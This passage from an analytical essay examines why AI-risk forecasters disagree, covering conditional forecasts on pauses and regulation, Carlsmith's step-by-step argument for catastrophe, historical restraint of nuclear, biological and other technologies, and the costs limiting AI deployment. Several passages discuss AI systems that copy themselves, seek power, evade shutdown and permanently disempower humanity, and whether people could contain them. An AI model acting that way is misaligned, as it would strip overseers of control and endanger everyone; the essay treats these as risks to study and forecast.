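The skeptics' forecasts barely move in percentage points, partly because they have so little room to fall. The one-hour question on US policies lowers their forecast by almost 30% in relative terms, close to the 35% fall in the concerned group. This similarity may be due to chance. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the eleven skeptics to see how much their results depended on chance, and concluded that the question probably looked more informative than it was.

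Slower development would reassure both groups even if nobody had agreed to it. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would be 10% rather than 25.8%, and the skeptics' would be 0.05% rather than 0.11%. Many skeptics expected very powerful systems eventually, so a slowdown made dangerous ones less likely to arrive before 2100. A collapse in funding would reassure them more than a six-month pause.

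### When restraint is a sign of danger

Rosenberg and colleagues do not treat the conditional forecasts as estimates of whether a policy would be good or bad in itself, because strict AI rules might be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 24% without a law, and the law would halve whatever risk exists. Governments pass it only after an accident shows that the risk without it would be 36%, so the forecast with the law is 18%. Comparing the two forecasts suggests that the law removes a quarter of the risk, when it actually removes half. The comparison can also overstate the law's effect, because a government that passes one good law may be competent in other ways that reduce the risk.

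The question about disabling a costly system is the clearest case. Switching off a dangerous AI is one of the most direct forms of restraint, yet learning that this had happened would raise the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe to 30%. The group apparently thought the power-seeking that led to the shutdown would raise their estimate of the risk more than the shutdown itself would lower it.

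The concerned group's answers show how hard it is to judge the effect of deadly AI accidents on the risk of catastrophe. In the ten-minute version of the question about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, their median forecast of existential catastrophe rose to 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version it fell to 17%, below the 23.4% they gave if the disasters did not happen. After more thought, some of them may have expected the disasters to provoke a strong response. But individual answers to the one-hour version ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median is a poor guide to what the group believed.

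Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. Riley thought such a finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and did not know which effect would be larger. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because the finding would show that people were testing AI well. Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%, because Ume thought a system that revealed these abilities would most likely be aligned.

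These forecasts may also poorly predict how people change their minds. The concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference, yet three of the six who lowered their forecasts during the project cited the reaction of policymakers and the public. Rosenberg and colleagues say the two seem inconsistent. One possible explanation is that a general rise in concern improves the prospects of many measures at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet, while a question about a single policy covers only a small part of that effect.

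The other three reductions had little to do with restraint. One participant had found less bleak evidence about how often early humans drove related species to extinction, another put more weight on an AI takeover that left some people alive, and the third gave no reason. In the closing survey, no concerned participant named policy responses as their main disagreement with the skeptics. Some skeptics named society's reaction, and one of them, Blake, thought the concerned group underestimated humanity's collective instinct for self-preservation. The skeptics may therefore have seen restraint as a larger part of the dispute than the concerned group did.

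### How much an answer is worth

An event can matter a great deal if it happens and still be a poor way to investigate a disagreement, because it may be very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for this with a measure called value of information. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to a question to improve their forecast of catastrophe, scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens. If the answer moves a forecast from p to q, the expected improvement is

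D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

Take a person who holds the concerned group's median views on a pause: a 5% chance that it happens, a 9% risk of catastrophe if it does and 21.75% if it doesn't. Their current forecast must be about 21.1%. Using logarithms to base 10, D is 0.023 if there is a pause and 0.00005 if there isn't, so the value of information is

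0.05 × 0.023 + 0.95 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.0012

Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth about 0.224 to this person. Learning the answer to the question about a pause would be worth roughly 0.5% of that. Among the actual concerned participants, the median share was 0.27%, and among the skeptics it was practically zero.

The other policy questions scored little better. The one about an international safety body scored highest in the concerned group, at 0.71%, while the one about a testing requirement scored zero in both groups. The question of whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates scored 2.4% in the concerned group, and the question about a war between major powers scored 2%. Policy by 2030 was evidently not among the topics either group most wanted to know about.

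Value of discrimination measures whether learning the answer to a question would bring two people's forecasts closer together. It is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer, so a negative value means they should expect to move further apart. Since the two people may disagree about how likely each answer is, Rosenberg and colleagues combine their probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. For the pause, probabilities of 5% and 3% combine to about 3.9%.

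They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, but percentage points show the main idea. The person in the example and a skeptic with median views are now about 21.01 points apart. A pause would leave them 8.91 points apart, and no pause would leave them 21.65 points apart. The expected gap is

0.039 × 8.91 + 0.961 × 21.65 ≈ 21.15

The question slightly widens the expected disagreement, although a pause would narrow it a lot. The concerned person's current forecast already includes a 5% chance of a pause, but the combined probability is only 3.9%, so the absence of a pause gets more weight than that person gave it. On the logarithmic scale, the median pair of opponents in the study would expect their disagreement to grow by about 1.5%.

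This also explains why the two questions about US policies gave different results. In the ten-minute version, the skeptics thought the policies much less likely than the concerned group did, and the expected disagreement of the median pair grew by 7%. In the one-hour version, the skeptics thought the policies more likely than the concerned group did, and the expected disagreement shrank very slightly. Whether to expect news about regulation to increase disagreement between the two groups therefore depends on which version of the skeptics' forecasts one believes.

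### Restraint in a step-by-step argument

Another way to estimate how much restraint matters is to make it a separate step in an argument for catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and estimates the probability that each holds by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones do. The argument concerns AI systems that plan and act towards goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the capability requirement as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.

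| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
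| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the original figures are still useful for comparing the steps.

Carlsmith's step about incentives is the closest to the 2023 question on non-deployment. The two groups' forecasts imply that, once powerful AI exists, the chance of wide deployment is roughly 95% for the concerned group and 77% for the skeptics. Replacing Carlsmith's 80% with these figures gives total probabilities of catastrophe of 6.1% and 4.9%. The substitution is imperfect because people can resist a strong incentive to deploy. But like the earlier calculation, it suggests that most people who accept the rest of the argument would not change their forecast much if they changed their minds only about deployment.

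The fifth step, correction, is whether people can contain or shut down systems that have begun to seek power. It leaves more room for disagreement. If correction were certain to fail, the total would be about 13%. If it failed only 4% of the time, the total would be 0.5%. James's comparison of society to an immune system applies mainly to this step. To reach the skeptics' 0.12% by changing this step alone, someone would have to think correction fails a little less than 1% of the time.

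Carlsmith emphasizes an extremely rapid jump in capabilities less than some other writers do. People who expect such a jump would presumably think correction is less likely to work.

A belief in restraint can also affect several steps at once. Governments that respond well might weaken the incentives to deploy, block systems that only look safe, and contain any that are deployed anyway. If that halved the probabilities of the second, fourth and fifth steps, the overall probability would fall to an eighth, about 0.6%. A forecaster's answer to a single policy question would not show the full effect, because it comes from a general confidence in society that influences several estimates.

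Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can mislead, however, because modest doubts about each step combine into great confidence about the result. One skeptic in the 2023 study answered questions based on Carlsmith's argument and arrived at about 0.002%, a hundredth of their existing forecast of 0.2%. They lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, because they had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 was so far away. This person's overall judgment was therefore about fifty times the figure they got by multiplying steps, a far larger difference than any exchange of views on deployment would make.

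### Larger sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written disagreement concerned four things: how soon AI will far surpass humans, whether it will develop goals that lead it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society will respond. They did not measure how much each contributes. Changing the forecasting question gives a rough idea, because if the gap between forecasts shrinks, whatever was changed probably contributed to it.

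| Question | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| The same, with the skeptics' non-deployment forecast for both groups | 16% | 0.12% | 134 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

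The six bad outcomes are the survey's three kinds of extinction, population collapse and two outcomes with very low well-being. The long-range figures come from the groups' forecasts of how likely it is that none of these will happen.

Giving forecasters the same view on non-deployment changes their forecasts much less than allowing for survivors does. The skeptics thought that some people would survive almost anything. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town reachable only by air or sea, and Ike pointed out that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in rural areas. Pascal replied that an AI might first spend years building a world in which few people lived out of reach. The difficulty of reaching everyone is connected to restraint, because an AI that needs decades to do it gives survivors more time to fight back.

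The length of the forecast period appears to matter even more. When the period runs to 3023, the groups nearly agree about the chance of something very bad. At the start of the project, Blake gave a 0.2% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, but on another forecasting platform Blake gave a 4% chance of human extinction by 2200. The two questions may not have covered the same causes, but much of Blake's optimism evidently applied only up to 2100. Restraint could delay a catastrophe from 2080 to 2130, which would count as a success in a forecast for 2100 without making humanity any safer in the long run.

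Beliefs about the AI's goals probably account for much of the remaining disagreement, though their effect is harder to isolate. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the skeptics gave about 0.02%. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Eve, a skeptic, replied that engineers would set limited goals, such as making many paper clips within a given time and budget, so the AI would gain nothing by taking over the world. Wesley answered that research on power-seeking also covers systems with limited goals. Kim thought that a very powerful AI would have little need to kill everyone, while a weaker one would have more need but would probably fail.

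Beliefs about AI's goals cannot fully explain the skeptics' low forecasts, as Gus's estimates show. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, which some other skeptics thought high, yet forecast only a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe. Something else must have reduced the risk by a factor of about 30. It could be superintelligence arriving late, the difficulty of causing extinction or an effective human response, but these figures are not enough to tell which.

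A theoretical solution to alignment that most careful experts accepted would lower the concerned group's forecasts more than a six-month pause would. The group gave each a 5% chance of happening. Its median forecast would fall to 9% after a pause and to 2% after a solution. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.10% after such a solution, and they would hardly change their forecasts after a pause either.

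Public debate offers similar evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and seldom over current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expected countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, while Yampolskiy thought people would get no second chance after an existential mistake.

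That dispute is more about correcting problems than about leaving AI unused. LeCun could expect everyone to use powerful AI and still think the danger manageable, because other AI systems would help with defense. Koçak and colleagues analyze public statements, which may differ from people's private reasons, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Still, their result is more consistent with the 2023 study than with the idea that forecasts of catastrophe depend mainly on whether forecasters expect people to leave powerful AI unused.

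Both groups in the 2023 study would also change their minds more readily if people like themselves had already done so. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would be 6%, compared with 32% if they did not, while the skeptics' median would not change. If the median superforecaster came to think AI extinction at least 5% likely, the skeptics' median would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes mainly as a sign that new evidence had appeared. News of a treaty or a strict law might likewise persuade each group only once the people it trusts had decided that the restraint was real.

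## What past restraint of dangerous technologies shows

People on both sides of the argument about restraint appeal to history. Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate whole jobs, argues that physics and economic incentives have already determined which technologies people will build. The Cosmos Institute quotes this view and rejects it. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues nearly the opposite of Mechanize, listing dozens of promising technologies that states and companies delayed or gave up, including some that people at the time thought inevitable.

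A reliable historical rate of restraint would be a good starting point for a forecast. The skeptics' forecasts imply a 23% chance that powerful AI goes largely unused once built, compared with 5% for the concerned group. Past cases might show which figure is more reasonable, but only if those cases resemble AI and someone has counted them fairly.

### Six cases

| Technology | Who gave up what | Value given up | How others could detect cheating | How long restraint lasted |
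|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most states gave up building them, but about ten have them | Great military value, little commercial value | Inspections of large nuclear plants | Since the treaty of 1968 |
| Biological weapons | Parties to the 1972 convention gave up all of them | Limited military value | Spying and defectors, with no routine inspections | Since 1972, but the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
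| Human reproductive cloning | Scientists and clinics gave up cloning people | Small | Rumors, publications and DNA tests | Since it first looked feasible in 1997 |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments | High scientific value, and later high commercial value | Colleagues, journals and funders | Less than a year, then strict rules for a few more |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Manufacturers gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Substantial, though substitutes existed | Measurements of the air | Since the protocol of 1987 |
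| Nuclear power | Italy and Germany closed their plants, and the US almost stopped building them | Billions of dollars a year | Nobody can hide a power plant | Since 1990 in Italy, and about 35 years between construction starts in the US |

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging evidence that states can resist a military advantage. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why so many governments accepted inspections. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so outsiders need to look inside to tell which. But nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn few other secrets. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw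 that inspections could reassure Moscow.

However, the strongest states mostly restrained other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed weaker countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty but kept their own arsenals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years just after the Second World War as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, but the discussions failed. The treaty is therefore much better evidence that two leading powers could keep AI from spreading to other countries than that they would give it up themselves.

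The Biological Weapons Convention placed stricter limits on its members but had weaker verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret program, and Western governments learned how large the program was only after a scientist defected in 1989. Violations are hard to detect because germs are invisible and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. Even so, no country now openly has a biological weapons program. Armies may have found these weapons fairly easy to give up because they had better ones. *What does it take to ban a thing?* makes this point about poison gas, which killed about 91,000 soldiers in the First World War, less than a tenth of all military deaths.

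Human cloning also offered little to most people. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED magazine regularly told its readers to get used to cloning as the future. Nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child since then, even though the United Nations declaration against cloning is not binding. Doctors had a strong reason to hold back anyway, because cloned animals often die early or have defects. A researcher in China did break a related taboo once by editing the genes of human embryos that became babies, but the authorities arrested him and the practice did not spread.

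The pause on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) is the closest precedent for a voluntary halt by researchers. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced the halt with safety rules, which US authorities relaxed within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, companies were selling insulin made by engineered bacteria. The pause worked because it was short and the field was small. It shows that scientists can stop for months to work out safeguards, and suggests they will start again once the safeguards look adequate.

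The phase-out of CFCs is the best example of an industry giving up a profitable product worldwide. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans until scientists found that they destroyed the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased them out over about two decades, with more time for poorer countries. Anyone with the right instruments could check whether emissions were falling. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The ban was easier to accept because manufacturers could sell substitutes and customers could still have refrigerators. A ban on powerful AI would be much harder to accept unless weaker or more specialized systems could do most of the same work.

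### When regulation and cost work together

Regulation and cost have both limited the use of nuclear power, and they are two of the reasons powerful AI might go unused. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that US reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. It attributes this mainly to safety rules that grew stricter and often changed during construction. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, points to the complexity of the technology as well as government policy. The two causes are hard to separate because each made the other worse. When utilities built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive even where it was legal.

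Holding back nuclear power has been expensive in absolute terms. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules, the United States could save about $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, by moving a fifth of its electricity generation from coal to nuclear power. Closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year in higher operating expenses and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement plants caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The benefits from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth only about $0.2 billion a year.

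Germany's decision also supports the skeptics' belief that people react to warning shots. The government chose to close the reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, from which the Japanese government has confirmed one radiation death. Italy had already voted against nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected its return in 2011. In both Germany and Italy, the reaction was well out of proportion to the harm the accidents did there.

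But not every country showed this restraint, and it may be weakening in the United States. France still gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. In May 2025, the White House ordered a reform of the US nuclear regulator, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the loosening of nuclear rules to power AI. A country that gave up a technology when it had cheap alternatives may reconsider when demand rises.

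### How closely AI resembles these cases

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, asking whether outsiders can distinguish each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Arms control is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors need to see a great deal and would learn too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They found five technologies in it, including drones and cyber weapons, and states had reached only one agreement on them, the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect AI to fall there too.

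Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the same problem as a range of acceptable inspection. Let τ be the probability that inspectors catch a state that is cheating. It must be high enough to deter cheating, but the access needed to achieve it must not expose so many secrets that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If inspections are necessary, an agreement is possible only when

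τ(minimum to deter cheating) ≤ τ(maximum that is safe to allow)

An agreement is possible if, for example, deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection and a state can safely allow enough access for a 70% chance. But if deterrence for AI requires an 80% chance and the state can safely allow only enough access for 50%, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would gain from restraint.

The prediction about AI is less certain than the historical finding. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies such as electricity that only improve weapons. They describe AI mainly as this kind of technology, so their rules would have kept much of it out of their data. They say that no international agreements limit the excluded technologies, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. States may have more to gain from limiting AI if both sides come to fear it.

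A technology can also become easier or harder to control over time. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites, by contrast, were few and easy to identify when states banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967. A decade later they had many uses, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and talks on anti-satellite weapons repeatedly failed. AI seems to be getting harder to control, as satellites did, which is a reason to negotiate early.

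AI resembles the successful cases mainly in that few companies make the chips it needs. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. The first is much easier to check, because production needs a few large, slow plants, while assembly can happen quickly at many military bases. Training a large AI model resembles production, because it needs a great many specialized chips. Using a finished model resembles assembly, because it can run in many places and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Chip controls are therefore more promising for preventing development than for keeping a finished system out of use. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that could run them.

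Even a large site's purpose can be hard to determine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a data center training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine, while a nuclear plant is obvious early in construction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that countries can agree to use reactors that are poorly suited to making bombs, but AI systems have no separate peaceful mode. A model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone make a nerve agent.

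AI's commercial value makes restraint harder still. Maas writes in a Verfassungsblog essay that states and companies held back more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI already earns money at each stage, and many companies are developing it. The only condition AI might meet is public dislike, judging by recent polling.

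The large sums in the nuclear example can mislead, because much of the benefit would have been cleaner air, which a utility cannot sell. AI Impacts says its biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have profited from the value at stake. An AI company can charge for its product directly, so it has more reason to resist a ban. AI Impacts also warns that AI may leave less room for lapses in restraint. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a partial ban removes part of the danger, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

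*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) questions whether history has any close parallel to AI, which might multiply economic output many times over, since few if any earlier technologies could have raised output even tenfold. It concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades. The essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* replies that policymakers do not know that AI will be so valuable, only that its developers say so, as the promoters of many other technologies have. This is a good reason to expect some early restraint, but it weakens as governments see more of what AI can do.

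### Why the base rate depends on the count

Cases of restraint are hard to count fairly because people remember the technologies that were built. Few have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, since nobody built it. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and thinks many more may have left no public record.

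A list of abandoned technologies has the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. Such a list can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens, because it leaves out cases where people went ahead. Some entries on such lists may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as plausible an explanation.

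Suppose engineers have developed 100 dangerous but useful technologies. People used 60 widely, dropped 30 because they cost too much and dropped 10 because they were dangerous. One historian counts every unused technology and finds that people dropped 40%. Another excludes the 30 that cost too much, since dropping them required no restraint, and gets 10 out of 70, or about 14%. The first count suits the 2023 question, which included high costs among the reasons for non-deployment, and the second suits a question about deliberate restraint. If half of the unused technologies of each kind have left no record, the historians will find only 25% and about 8%.

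In real cases, too, the rate of restraint depends on which countries are counted. If about ten of the 31 to 38 states that started or considered a nuclear weapons program built the weapons, roughly 70% held back. But all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council built them, so the rate among those great powers is zero. The overall rate is more relevant to whether a typical country would give up powerful AI, but the great-power rate is more relevant to whether the United States and China would, and they are the countries most likely to build it first.

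Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. This total overstates how often rivals restrain themselves voluntarily, because it includes agreements that winners imposed on a defeated enemy, such as the Treaty of Versailles. It also leaves out restraint that never needed an agreement.

Even a perfect count would leave a lot of uncertainty, because so few past technologies closely resemble powerful AI. One simple method, the rule of succession, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After s cases of restraint in n comparable cases, it estimates the chance of restraint in the next case as

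(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If nobody has ever given up a technology with as much military and commercial value as powerful AI, the estimate depends on how many past technologies are comparable. It is 1/4, or 25%, if only two are comparable, and 1/20, or 5%, if 18 are. These figures are close to the 23% and 5% implied by the two groups' forecasts. The groups could therefore agree on every historical fact and still disagree about as much as they do, because one thinks that more past technologies are comparable.

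### Delay, partial limits and lasting restraint

The six cases look less encouraging by the standard of the 2023 question, development without wide deployment. Nuclear power, CFCs and recombinant DNA would fail, because nuclear power still produces about a fifth of US electricity, industry used CFCs for decades before the ban, and biologists now splice genes routinely. Biological weapons and human cloning come closest to passing, but both offered much less than powerful AI would. Nuclear weapons, which about ten governments have, are a borderline case because the question didn't define "widely deployed".

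The length of past pauses is another difficulty. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* says that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. A pause of that length would last until 2100 only if it began in 2050 or later.

History offers good evidence that governments and scientists can delay dangerous technologies and limit some of their uses. It also shows that a modest accident can provoke a strong reaction. But in none of the six cases did rival great powers clearly give up, for decades, a technology with both great military and great commercial value. Lasting non-deployment of powerful AI through deliberate restraint therefore looks unlikely, though there are too few comparable cases to rule out a figure as high as the skeptics'.

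## Whether costs and slow adoption limit deployment

High costs could keep powerful AI out of wide use even if no one deliberately restrains it. But costs would have to stay high for a long time, and computing is only one of them.

### What a firm pays to use AI

A firm that puts an AI system to work pays for computing. It also pays for integration, which means connecting the system to its records and reorganizing work around it. It pays people to supervise the system, and it pays to comply with regulations. Finally, it faces liability, meaning what it can expect to lose through the system's mistakes in compensation, repairs and lost customers. A firm that cares only about money will deploy the system when

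computing + integration + supervision + compliance + liability < value of the work

If a person could do the work instead, the AI is worth at most what that person would cost the firm, including the cost of the person's mistakes.

Suppose an accounting firm pays a person $100 to prepare a tax return. An AI system can do it with $1 of computing, but 1% of its returns contain an error that costs $8,000 to fix. The table gives invented costs per return for this system and three modified versions of it. The second reviewer in the example catches half the errors.

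| Cost per return | Original system | Free computing | Second reviewer | Half as many errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Integration | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Supervision | $25 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| Compliance | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Liability | $80 | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| **Total** | **$120** | **$119** | **$105** | **$80** |

The firm should reject the original system, even if computing were free. Adding a second reviewer lowers the total cost more than free computing would, but still leaves it above $100. The system becomes worth using only when its developer halves the error rate.

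Cheaper computing therefore matters little where errors are expensive. But better AI can lower several costs at once, because a more reliable system needs less supervision and one that writes software can do some of its own integration. Changes in the law can also make a bad system profitable. If customers could recover only a quarter of their losses, the original system's total cost would fall to $60 and the firm would deploy it, although the errors would do as much harm as before.

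Published prices for AI projects usually cover only computing. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, pointed out that the agents' instructions ran to many thousands of lines. Google did not say how much human work went into the instructions or into earlier attempts. If engineers spent 200 hours on this work at $100 an hour, computing made up less than 5% of the total cost.

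### A forecast with a price in it

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated how likely both cost and regulation were to be barriers. One worked on AI at the drug company GSK and the other at OpenAI, and they wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of computing, robot bodies and a share of training. They broke the question into ten requirements and estimated the chance of meeting each one, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

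| Requirement | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Not an obstacle |
| Computing costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
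| Early AI systems do not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The 16% came mainly from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would need a rate within a factor of 10,000 of this. They thought 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that hardware would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years.

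They gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing progress by 2043. They expected people to fear for their jobs and governments to fear for national security as machines that could think and talk became cheaper. They also gave a 10% chance that early AI systems would cause a delay, perhaps by warning humans to slow down.

By late 2026, the 16% looks too low for office work. Performing 10²⁰ operations a second takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At around $2 an hour per chip, one human equivalent would cost $200,000 an hour. AI agents now do programming that would take a skilled person several hours, at a tiny fraction of that cost, so they evidently need far less computing for this work than the comparison with the brain suggested.

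Prices have also fallen. Google's agents processed 2.6 billion tokens (small units of text) for $916.92, or about 35 cents per million. In spring 2023, OpenAI charged at least $30 per million for GPT-4, so the same number of tokens would have cost at least $78,000. Part of the difference probably comes from discounts for text that the agents read repeatedly. At $25 an hour, $916.92 would pay for less than 37 hours of human work, which is probably less time than a student needs to write a simple operating system as a course project.

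These comparisons don't refute the forecast, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI to do nearly everything, including physical labor. But their test was stricter than wide deployment requires. Their limit of $25 an hour was higher than the wages of 90% of the world's workers, so an AI that cost $50 an hour would fail the test and still undercut many lawyers and engineers in rich countries. The 30% estimate for regulation is harder to judge so far, since governments have until 2043 to act.

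In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forum discussion of the essay, a commenter raised the same objection that applies to the skeptics' long chains of events, which is that some of the steps tend to occur together. If computing becomes cheap, for example, chip production has probably grown a lot too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that each figure already assumes success at the earlier steps, but they may not have raised the later figures enough. They discuss this danger themselves, using the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination in 2015 by multiplying six stages at 50% each. Another commenter suspected double counting, because the 60% for algorithms seemed to allow for practical difficulties that came up again in later steps.

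### Why use lags behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow adoption in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the economy enormously but took decades to do so. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly.

In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor, and early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, people and organizations adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models alone can't remove the later limits, which come from habits,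 organizations and laws.

*Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' review of the essay, describes several of its examples. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorized knowledge, which is a small part of practicing law. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Much of what workers know is unwritten, so an AI can't learn it from documents. Developers must instead learn from how people use each version, which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in charge of AI because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be profitable. Supervision and liability would then remain large costs in the deployment rule even after computing became cheap.

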